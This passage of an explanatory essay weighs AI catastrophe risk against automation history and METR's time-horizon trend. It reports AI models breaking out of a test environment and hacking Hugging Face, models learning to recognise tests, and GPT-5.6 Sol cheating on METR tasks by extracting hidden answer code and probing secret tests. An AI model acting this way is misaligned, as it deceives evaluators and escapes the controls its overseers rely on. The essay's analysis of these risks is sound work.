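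Carlsmith's 5% largely excludes this slow route. He counted only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, and he explicitly left out cases in which AI puts power into the wrong human hands. Perfectly aligning individual systems would lower his estimate a great deal, but it might not prevent the slow route. That route would also be harder to recognise, because there might never be a trillion-dollar disaster to alert anyone.

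### What has changed since Carlsmith wrote

The early premises look stronger than they did in 2021. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect this within a decade, and a few think it has already happened. Raising Carlsmith's probability for feasibility from 65% to 90% would increase his original overall estimate to about 7%.

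The incentives are also easier to see. Carlsmith's main doubt was that narrow tools might do the valuable work, but AI agents now write much of the software that goes into new AI systems. Governments have their own motives. In 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches humans in every domain. President Trump has called AI a race the country must win.

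The evidence on alignment is mixed. Thorstad is right that current language models understand instructions and moral reasons far better than the boat-racing program did, which should make crude misunderstandings rarer. But Carlsmith's figure was as low as 40% partly because he expected ordinary tests to expose dangerous systems before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes that expectation less reliable.

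Carlsmith's list of what power-seeking might look like includes breaking out of a contained environment and hacking. OpenAI's models did both when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The damage was nowhere near the trillion dollars that Carlsmith sets as the threshold for a high-impact failure, and a model can do both without a lasting desire for power.

Nobody has yet had to contain a failure as large as the one Carlsmith describes, so recent events provide little evidence about whether people could. The superforecasters put the chance of losing control after such a failure at 5%, Carlsmith at 40% and Kokotajlo at 95%. Carlsmith's other 2021 figures give a total of 0.6% when combined with the superforecasters' estimate and 12% when combined with Kokotajlo's.

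## Earlier waves of automation, from looms to cash machines

The most common reassurance about AI is that earlier generations also feared machines, yet work and living standards recovered. Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) notes that agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, but this did not leave two-fifths of the workforce permanently unemployed. The recoveries were real, but some took longer than a working life, and they depended on a condition that advanced AI might remove. They are also evidence about jobs and pay, whereas Carlsmith's argument is about who controls the future.

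### From the Luddites to Leontief

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machinery, partly because they feared it would replace them. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) describes workers in Nottingham who cared more about low wages and working practices, though the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly did want to slow mechanisation. The paper finds no evidence that machines caused large-scale unemployment. Workers' leaders of the time complained about long hours in the mills, which suggests that work was not scarce.

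By one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, British wages hardly rose before 1815, and by the mid-1850s they were still less than 30% above their level in the 1780s. That is under 0.4% a year for about seventy years. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages grew by 12%, so most of the early gains did not go to workers. Even the small rise in pay came with longer hours and more dangerous workplaces. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers' trade quite rapidly after 1815. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but those new jobs did little to help middle-aged weavers.

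David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, at first thought machinery benefited everyone. As *Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs* explains, he expected cheaper goods to leave people with money to spend on other things, and displaced workers to find jobs producing those. In 1821 he changed his mind and wrote that machinery was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He reasoned that an employer who pays for a machine has less left to pay workers. In his example, an employer sets half his men to building a machine for a year, and his fund for employing people then shrinks from £13,000 to £5,500. Ricardo considered this a rather special case, and he expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, the demand for labour.

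John Maynard Keynes took a similar view of the long run in 1930, during a slump. He called technological unemployment a temporary pain of adjustment and suggested that his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week. The idea was more plausible than it now sounds, because the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. Mokyr and colleagues calculate that the same rate of decline would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015. Hours fell a long way over the whole period, but people also took much of the productivity gains as new goods and services.

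In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They warned that computers combined with automatic machinery would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. The American unemployment rate, then a little above 5%, fell to about 3.5% by 1969.

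Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, gave a memorable warning about automation. In Leontief (1979), *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, he noted that handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier and now took a few dozen. He thought people had absorbed such progress painlessly until the 1940s by working less, but the working week had since stopped shrinking, so further automation would cause involuntary unemployment. In Leontief (1983), *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, he predicted that the human role in production would diminish as that of farm horses had, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors".

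The evidence at first seemed to support Leontief. Unemployment in the United States stayed above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, and each business cycle had left it higher than the one before. That pattern did not last. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) lists several later periods with unemployment at or below 5.5%, but adds that Leontief was right to expect greater inequality. Jeremy Rifkin was no more accurate in 1995, when he approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to meet all demand.

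In 1984 Leontief and Faye Duchin projected the effect of computers on American jobs, including the clerical jobs that made up almost a fifth of employment. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) identified one of the projection's mistakes. Leontief and Duchin had assumed a revolution in how offices worked, but took the growth in demand for office services from an ordinary government forecast. If computers make a service much cheaper, people will buy more of it, and companies will invent new services. Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that clerical employment would fall significantly.

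They were right about the following years, but office and administrative jobs later shrank as a share of American employment, to about 12% by the early 2020s on a slightly different classification. Leontief predicted the decline in clerical work too early, and he was wrong about workers in general because jobs grew in other kinds of work.

### Why the work came back

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains both the losses and the recoveries by treating production as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (displacement). It also lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines bring some labour back (reinstatement).

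In the simplest version of the model, every task takes an equal share of spending, and

total wages = share of tasks that people do × total output

Suppose there are ten tasks, people do six of them, and output is worth 100. Total wages are then 60.

| What changes | Share of tasks people do | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take one task and output rises by 5% | 50% | 105 | 52.5 |
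| Machines take one task and output rises by 30% | 50% | 130 | 65 |
| Output rises by 5% and a new human task replaces an old machine task | 60% | 105 | 63 |

Workers can lose from a machine that is only slightly better than they are, because it takes over their task without adding much to output. A much better machine may raise output enough to leave them better off. With the numbers above, workers break even when output rises by 20%.

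Each task lost to automation requires a larger increase in output than the one before to keep total wages from falling. When people do only two of the ten tasks and lose one, output must double. When they lose the last one, no increase is large enough. The model therefore explains two centuries of recovery, but it does not imply that the recoveries will continue.

Mokyr and colleagues give much the same reason for the recovery from the Industrial Revolution. Machines then could replace only a limited range of human activities. They could not read, reason, compare or make snap decisions, so factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new industries needed people for nearly everything. Economists of the time largely failed to foresee those industries.

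The balance between displacement and reinstatement has already shifted. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In their account, new tasks need not appear as fast as old ones disappear.

### What happened to bank tellers

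American banks installed about 400,000 cash machines, which took over the most routine part of a teller's job. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers still rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, from about 500,000 to about 550,000.

Bessen explains this by separating the number of tellers in each branch from the number of branches. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. A branch that needed fewer staff was cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Multiplying the two changes gives:

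(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

On these figures, urban teller jobs would have fallen by about 7%, whereas cash machines alone would have cut them by 35%. Tellers also spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards, which was a small case of reinstatement.

Looser banking rules, as well as cheaper branches, helped protect tellers' jobs. States had long limited where banks could open branches, but they relaxed those limits in the same period, and Congress completed the change for banking across state lines in 1994. Many more tellers might have lost their jobs to cash machines under the old rules.

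Cash machines had replaced one task inside the branch, but after 2010 customers began to bank by phone and no longer needed a branch for most purposes. Banks closed thousands of branches, and by the early 2020s only about 350,000 tellers remained.

Forecasters who were more optimistic than Leontief about jobs also got tellers wrong. Hunt and Hunt reproduce a projection by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the American government's employment statistics agency, that the number of tellers would grow from about 539,000 in 1982 to 693,000 in 1995. The agency expected automation to subtract only about 4%. Even in 2010 there were far fewer tellers than it had projected for 1995. Whether tellers seem to prove that automation destroys jobs depends on the dates chosen, because the decline in their numbers came after 2010.

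### What if machines can do the new tasks too?

Horses had a similar history on a larger scale, and for a long time it was reassuring. Canals spread in England after 1750, and a horse could pull fifty times as much cargo on water as on land. Some observers expected that far fewer horses would be needed, but cheaper transport led people to move more goods. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the railway then cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses also carried railway passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the work that horses did in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

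The number of horses and mules in America grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. By 1960 only three million were left. Horses had survived the telegraph and the locomotive because each replaced them in a few tasks and created related ones for them to do. The internal combustion engine eventually took over those tasks too. Someone predicting the future of horses in 1900 could have pointed to a long record of successful adaptation.

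Economists often answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if a machine is better than a person at every task, its advantage will be smaller at some, and people can specialise in those. The argument is correct, but it does not guarantee people a living. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the three acres a farmer needs ploughed each day, the tractor saves a fifth of its day and can haul ten more ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and employing it is worth what those ten ton-miles would earn. If that is less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer will get rid of it.

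*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how wages could change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a human can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that the simplest are automated first. If ever more complex tasks remain for people, wages can rise forever, because growing numbers of machines make the remaining human work more valuable. If there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment, because many displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks.

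Pascual Restrepo, who helped build the original task model, reached a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If the computing power needed to do an accountant's daily work could earn $5 in other uses, no company would pay an accountant much more than $5 a day. People could still do some work in areas that do not hold back growth, but labour's share of national income would approach zero.

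Neither paper predicts this, but both show that the earlier model's comforting result relied on assuming that people would be better than machines at some of the new tasks. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that this assumption might hold because humans are a social species and want other humans involved in what they buy. Few people, for example, would watch two robots play tennis. The remaining jobs for horses, such as racing and pony rides, also require an actual horse, but they employ far fewer horses than farming did.

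People could also live well without wages if they owned a share of the machines or received a share of the income from them. Leontief himself said that people are not horses, because they can reason and vote. He proposed a shorter working week with government support for incomes, and he opposed anything that would obstruct technical progress.

### The labour market in 2026

AI had not caused widespread unemployment by the autumn of 2026, but there were signs of trouble for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", reported that young workers' employment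 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Other researchers found even less. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations they studied. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

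The Danish data covered only the first two years of chatbots, when they were much less capable than the systems of 2026. The gap for young Americans might also reflect higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom in technology, although the Stanford team tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same companies. If AI caused the gap, it looks like displacement that reinstatement has not yet offset and may never offset. A temporary decline and a permanent one would produce similar numbers in their early years.

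The history of automation has not reassured all economists about AI. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites a poll in which 35% to 40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment.

### When a precedent carries over

A precedent is a reason to expect the same outcome only if the causes of that outcome are still present. A bridge that has carried lorries safely for fifty years will probably carry the next one, because its girders are as strong as before, but that record is no reason to expect it to carry a lorry ten times as heavy.

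Schneider and Vipond argue that an economist in 1750 with excellent data and modern statistical methods could not have predicted the following century from the decades before it. They consider the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, possibly the only precedent for what technologists expect from AI, because it may have displaced workers on a scale unmatched since. Wages lagged for two generations during that revolution.

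Recoveries followed earlier waves of automation because people remained better than machines at enough valuable tasks. This is still true of present AI systems in a large part of the economy, and while it is, the historical record deserves weight. But the record cannot show that people will keep this advantage, and the dispute is about what happens if they lose it.

The record has a second limitation, which matters more for human survival. The recovery of wages after earlier automation is not evidence about whether a capable machine would seek power, and none of Carlsmith's six premises is about jobs. A misaligned system could take control while every worker had a good job, and AI could stay under its owners' control even during mass unemployment.

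The history of automation and work bears directly on only one route to existential catastrophe, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it begins with companies and governments no longer needing people. If new human tasks keep appearing, that process may never get far. But if labour's share of income approaches zero, as in Restrepo's model, people would depend heavily on their votes. Leontief counted on those votes, but Kulveit and colleagues fear they would lose their influence.

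Intelligent people with good data have repeatedly predicted the end of work, and each time they have been wrong about the date. This is a fair reason to distrust anyone who infers mass unemployment from a list of things machines can do, but a weaker reason to distrust warnings about loss of control, which rest on different assumptions. The right way to judge those warnings is to check what the forecaster assumed would not change, as Hunt and Hunt did with Leontief's forecast.

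### A record with no extinctions in it

Some people draw a broader comfort from history, namely that humanity has come through every technology so far. But no surviving society can have its own extinction in its records. Imagine 1,000 civilisations for which new technology is harmless, and another 1,000 for which each great wave of technology carries a 20% chance of extinction. After five waves all of the first group remain, and about 328 of the second:

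1,000 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 328

Historians in both groups would look back on five waves of automation and no extinctions, so a historian who did not know which group she was in could not use that record to estimate the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether she could infer from her own existence that she probably belongs to the larger, safer group of survivors.

History is still useful evidence even though only survivors can study it, and this limitation does not show that the risk of extinction is high. Survivors can study near misses, disasters that killed many people but not everyone, and the extinctions of other species. Dangerous technologies should usually leave some of these behind. Looms and tractors caused much misery but no near-extinctions, which is good evidence that they did not threaten human survival.

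### Gorillas and the second species

People worried about AI also use historical analogies, and the same test applies to those. Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas and humans shared the world, but humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo uses the term "second species argument" for the general idea that building machines more intelligent than ourselves would leave us in the gorillas' position.

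Humans endangered gorillas by clearing forests, hunting and spreading disease, mostly without any plan to harm them as a species. That part of the analogy carries over, since a more capable group can destroy a less capable one by pursuing its own ends. The gorillas' later recovery also fits the analogy. Conservationists helped mountain gorillas recover from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand by 2018 because enough people cared, and the gorillas had little influence over either the decline or the recovery.

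Gorillas did not design humans, however, or test early versions and choose which to keep, as AI developers do with their systems. AI systems also lack the evolutionary past that LeCun and Zador blame for the human drive to dominate. The analogy therefore supports the claim that living alongside much more capable beings with conflicting goals would be dangerous. It cannot show that AI systems will have conflicting goals, which is the harder part of Carlsmith's argument and the part Thorstad disputes.

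The horse analogy also needs care when people use it to predict human extinction. Horse numbers fell mainly because owners controlled breeding and had little reason to replace their old animals, which many farmers kept. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6%. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children, so economic uselessness alone would not reduce their population in the same way. It would have to come with a loss of control over land, food or political power.

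### Does AI have to spread slowly?

History is a more promising guide to how fast AI will change the world than to whether the change will turn out well. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to estimate speed in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed societies and remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so they expect transformative effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

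In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Organisations that adopt it have to redesign jobs, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. In areas where errors can kill, such as medicine, they have good reason to take their time.

Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, as the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. At first, owners simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came when they gave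 each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so most waited until the old one wore out. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau applies David's account to AI and concludes that weak productivity growth so far does not prove the technology is overhyped.

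This precedent applies fairly well to hospitals, banks, courts and most other workplaces, because they still have old procedures and staff to retrain. Software spreads faster than motors, since a company can start using a new model without replacing any equipment, but a hospital cannot change its medical responsibilities overnight. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. Even if it does, that change could take fifty years.

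A better objection is that an AI developer can use its own models for its own research. It has them before any customer does, its staff know how they work, and it needs no regulator's permission to let them write code or run experiments, so the delays David described hardly apply. If AI speeds up AI research, the systems could become much more capable before most businesses have decided whether to buy the previous year's version.

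Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until nearly everyone had one. The dynamo made possible a long series of further improvements across the economy. The microscope helped people make discoveries, and it can change science even if very few people own one. They consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

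Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, and Thorstad's point that the slowest step limits the whole applies to laboratories too. If coding takes up half of the time needed for a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, which is less than twice as fast. For research to speed up much more, AI would have to shorten the other steps as well, such as running experiments. We cannot tell from the history of factory electrification whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as the median outcome, not a certainty, and give no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also stress how badly people predict technology's effects on society. Most observers did not foresee the harm from AI companions, while the widely expected manipulation of elections with AI did not happen.

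Slow adoption would still provide real protection. An AI system seeking power would have less to seize if people still ran the power stations, armies and factories, and RAND's study suggests that it would need control of such systems to threaten extinction. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which did not depend on any organisation adopting them. Slow adoption gives people decades to notice gradual disempowerment, if that is the main danger, but far less warning of a failure that starts inside a developer's own computers.

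## METR's time-horizon trend and what it can predict

How much warning people would get of a failure inside a laboratory depends partly on how quickly AI systems improve. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The horizons have grown very fast, but using the chart to predict a date requires choices that the measurements cannot settle.

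### How METR builds the measure

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions complete enough for a newcomer and results that a computer can score. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes.

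METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

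P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting h to 12 hours and β to 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The curve gives 82% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 33% on 40-hour tasks. It puts the model's 80% time horizon at about 1.2 hours.

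Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to a model working alone for that long. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks that vary in difficulty for the model. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

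### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five rows below come from a table METR (2026) published in January. The intervals show how much each estimate could have changed if METR had drawn a different set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | Before |
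| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | After |

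The correction removed an extra term that had been included in the curve-fitting by mistake. According to METR (2026), the term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent results by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would take Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes, well inside its interval.

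Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Mythos Preview, which it takes from a news report. Both intervals are so wide that the table cannot show which model is better. The table does show that horizons grew at least 40-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, even if one compares the top of GPT-4's interval with the bottom of Opus 4.6's.

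### When would a model reach a working month?

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours (12 × 2^3.8 ≈ 167). METR has published three doubling times that could be used to estimate a date from this, each from a line fitted to data from a different period.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
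| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 |

The choice of window moves the date by more than a year. The long window includes more models, so one odd result affects it less. The short window may capture a real change in how companies train AI, but it depends heavily on a few recent models, whose intervals are the widest. If a government needs two years to pass a law, the horizon would grow 13-fold in that time at the slowest of these rates and about 300-fold at the fastest.

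The starting point matters as much as the window. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 66 hours, the 131-day trend would reach a working month in about six months, but if it was five hours, that would take 22 months.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two fits used mostly the same models. GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell by 35% on the enlarged suite and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

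### Fifty per cent success is a low bar

All of those dates assume a 50% success rate. At 80%, Opus 4.6 starts from about 1.2 hours and would need 7.1 doublings to reach a working month, which at 131 days each would take until late summer 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.6's predecessor a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success on the older suite, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

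Some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, as one of the method's main authors points out in a note on its limits (METR 2026). Nobody can currently measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range, more than METR has in its whole suite.

The 80% horizon is also not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve. When METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve became steeper to fit the perfect scores on short tasks.

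An AI system too unreliable for a bank to use can still be dangerous, because an intruder needs to get in only once. With a 20% chance on each of ten independent attempts, the intruder has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A model's attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks show, so ten tries help less than this calculation suggests. Still, for some threats even a 50% horizon may be too strict a measure.

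### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Horizons also vary by type of work. Mathematics has horizons similar to those of METR's tasks, but tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen have horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

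Better evidence about real work has been available since September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

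In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, or about two doublings at most.

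A slower rate of growth would matter more than a lower starting level, because the gap would keep widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. Putting OpenAI's percentages into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two ranges, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, between METR's two slower rates. This rough calculation uses two points in each month, but it suggests that, on real work, AI is becoming able to do long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones.

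METR added messier tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

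### Running out of long tasks

A test can find a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated, and the score is only a lower bound. METR (2026) already described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, and none was over 30. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and a forecast of a 167-hour horizon extends the trend to tasks more than five times longer than any in the suite.

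Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate greatly. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate.

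Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR's analyst found that an estimated length could easily be wrong by a factor of four, and that allowing for such noise might lower the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%. These errors affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, reran the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look too short and so change the slope of the trend.

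### When models cheat

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

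The model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated these attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR considered neither number a reliable measure of what the model could do.

The cheating makes capability harder to measure, but it is also evidence about alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued a high score by means its testers had ruled out, as the boat-racing program did in a much simpler way. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to spot. METR would worry more if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

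### Will the doubling time hold?

METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale partly because an exponential trend matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence that no plateau is coming.

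Small changes in the doubling time have little effect at first but compound over many doublings. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days. Ten doublings at that rate would take 3.6 years. If each took 10% less time than the one before, ten would take 2.3 years, and if each took 10% more, 5.7 years. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings would fit into 3.6 years, because each is shorter than the last by the same proportion.

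There are reasons to expect the trend to speed up and reasons to expect it to slow down. A system that could do everything people can do would have no finite time horizon, so the curve would have to bend upwards before such a system existed. AI may also speed up its own development, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before. The trend could slow because companies cannot multiply their spending on computing power forever, and because training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters who use the time horizon to predict dates have to assume whether the trend will change, and that assumption can move their dates by decades.

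### The same problem in economic growth

Economists face a similar choice about which years to extrapolate from. Charles Jones has pointed out that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, a rate that doubles income every 35 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this period without raising the growth rate for long, so someone who looked only at these years would expect AI to leave it near 2% too.

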